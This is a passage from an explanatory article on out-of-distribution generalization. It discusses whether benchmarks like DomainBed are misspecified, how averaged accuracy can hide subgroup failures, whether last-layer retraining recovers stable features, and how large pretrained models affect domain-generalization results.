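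Whether a benchmark is misspecified therefore depends on its purpose. A dataset with accuracy on the line is a poor tool for finding out whether a model relies on unstable features. But if it is a fair sample of the places where people will use the model, ERM's success on it suggests that discarding features would lose more accuracy than it saves. If researchers instead select datasets because ordinary accuracy is misleading there, the results can show that a method protects against such shifts, but not how often a hospital will face one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which would at least make the shifts realistic.

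Another defence follows from Wang and Veitch's causal families. If an image benchmark is anticausal and its class frequencies vary, IRM enforces the wrong invariance, so we would expect it to fail. But DomainBed also included adversarial matching within classes, which is designed to enforce the right invariance in this case, and its average was no better than ERM's. On VLCS, where class frequencies do vary, it reached 80.2% with settings chosen on the test domain, compared with 77.8% for ERM. Ordinary adversarial matching reached 80.1%, however, so the gain did not come from matching within classes. These results weaken the defence but don't refute it, because adversarial training may not achieve the intended invariance.

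### Averages that hide failures

Even a benchmark with accuracy on the line may contain harmful shifts that affect only some of its examples. Suppose 80% of the patients at a new hospital resemble those in training and 20% do not. Model A is right for 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, while model B is right for 90% and 50%. Model B has higher overall accuracy (82% versus 78%) but is much worse for the second group.

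Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this happens in widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, uses gradients to search the test data for subsets in which accuracy on the line does not hold. They report that these subsets are semantically coherent, meaning that their examples have something recognisable in common. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they also separated out the examples that models most often get wrong, to avoid confusing spurious correlations with cases that are simply difficult.

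A search through many subsets will find some in which better models do worse, even if only by chance. Chance is less likely here because the subsets are coherent, and a further check would be to test whether the pattern also holds for models not used in the search. If it does, the average accuracies in DomainBed and similar benchmarks can't show that ERM is safe for every group of patients. They also can't show that an invariance method would do better for patients for whom ERM predicts poorly, because that would require comparing the methods on those subsets.

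### Does ordinary training already learn the stable factors?

On this account, ERM's representation φ already contains the stable factors, and the mistake is in the last layer, the simple predictor w that turns φ(x) into a label. If so, fitting a better w is enough, and φ doesn't need a penalty that removes unstable factors.

The synthetic example used to test ACTIR shows the difference this can make. In that example, the unstable bit x₂ usually matches the label in training but not in the test domain. Suppose ERM has learned φ(x) = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the stable bit. The table gives the best last layer for three different sets of labelled data.

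| Data used to fit the last layer | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 1.10 | 1.55 | 10% |
| Data in which x₂ is right half the time | 1.10 | 0 | 75% |
| Data from the test domain | 1.10 | −2.20 | 90% |

The representation is the same in every row. The second and third rows correspond to last-layer retraining, in which engineers keep φ and fit a new w on a small labelled set. That set either comes from the new domain or has no association between the label and the unstable factor. To build a set without that association, engineers have to know what the unstable factor is, which is more than IRM requires them to know.

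Domain-adjusted regression, a later proposal by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, also leaves φ unchanged. It adjusts φ(x) in each training domain to put all the domains on a common scale, then fits one linear predictor to the adjusted data. In an anticausal task, the adjustment has to account for class frequencies, because the mean and spread of φ(x) depend on the proportion of patients who are ill.

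Retraining the last layer can also help show whether a failure comes from the representation φ or from the weights w. If a new w fitted to plenty of labelled target data works well, φ contained the necessary information and ERM had weighted it badly. If it works poorly, the stable factors are missing from φ or are not linearly accessible, and a different φ is needed. Bad weighting seems to be part of the problem for the pathology networks described at the beginning, since a simple classifier could usually recover the cancer type from Phikon-v2's representation. But in the ACTIR experiments, adjusting ERM's last layer with ten labelled examples hardly helped, possibly because the adjustment was too short. How far bad weighting explains a failure therefore has to be tested for each network, with enough labelled data.

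### What larger pretrained models change

On most datasets, the networks in DomainBed were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection consisting mainly of photographs. With ERM, accuracy on PACS was 97.8% when photographs were the hidden domain, 88.1% for paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. Photographs may be easier to classify, and they were also hardly a new domain for a network pretrained on photographs.

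Larger networks and pretraining collections have since raised the scores considerably. ERM reached 47.2% on Terra Incognita in DomainBed. HyperAI's leaderboard of published results, *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, lists several methods with stronger pretrained networks at 60.7% to 69.6%. One of them, GMDG, scores 60.7% on its own and 65.0% with SWAD on the same network, so weight averaging seems to add about four points even to a strong network.

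The gap between 47.2% and these later scores is much larger than the gaps between methods in DomainBed, which suggests that the choice of pretrained network matters more than the choice of method. This evidence is not conclusive, because the entries also differ in method and tuning, and a leaderboard does not enforce a common protocol. Measuring what an invariance method adds would require comparing it with ERM on the same pretrained network, with the settings for both chosen in the same way.

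Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as an unseen domain. If a network has already learned from millions of sketches on the web, holding out the PACS sketches no longer tests whether it can handle an unfamiliar style. The pretraining data may also include some of the test images, since the common benchmarks have been public for years. High accuracy is still useful for classifying sketches, but it is weak evidence that the network will work on scans from a hospital whose equipment and patients are absent from the pretraining data. Images collected after pretraining, or kept private until the test, would give a cleaner comparison.

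In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that models need to be more robust to spurious correlations in some critical situations. He disputes the assumption, now made by some researchers, that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate predictions in deployment. Test results from de Jong and colleagues support his view, since most of the pathology networks they tested grouped images more by medical centre than by cancer type.
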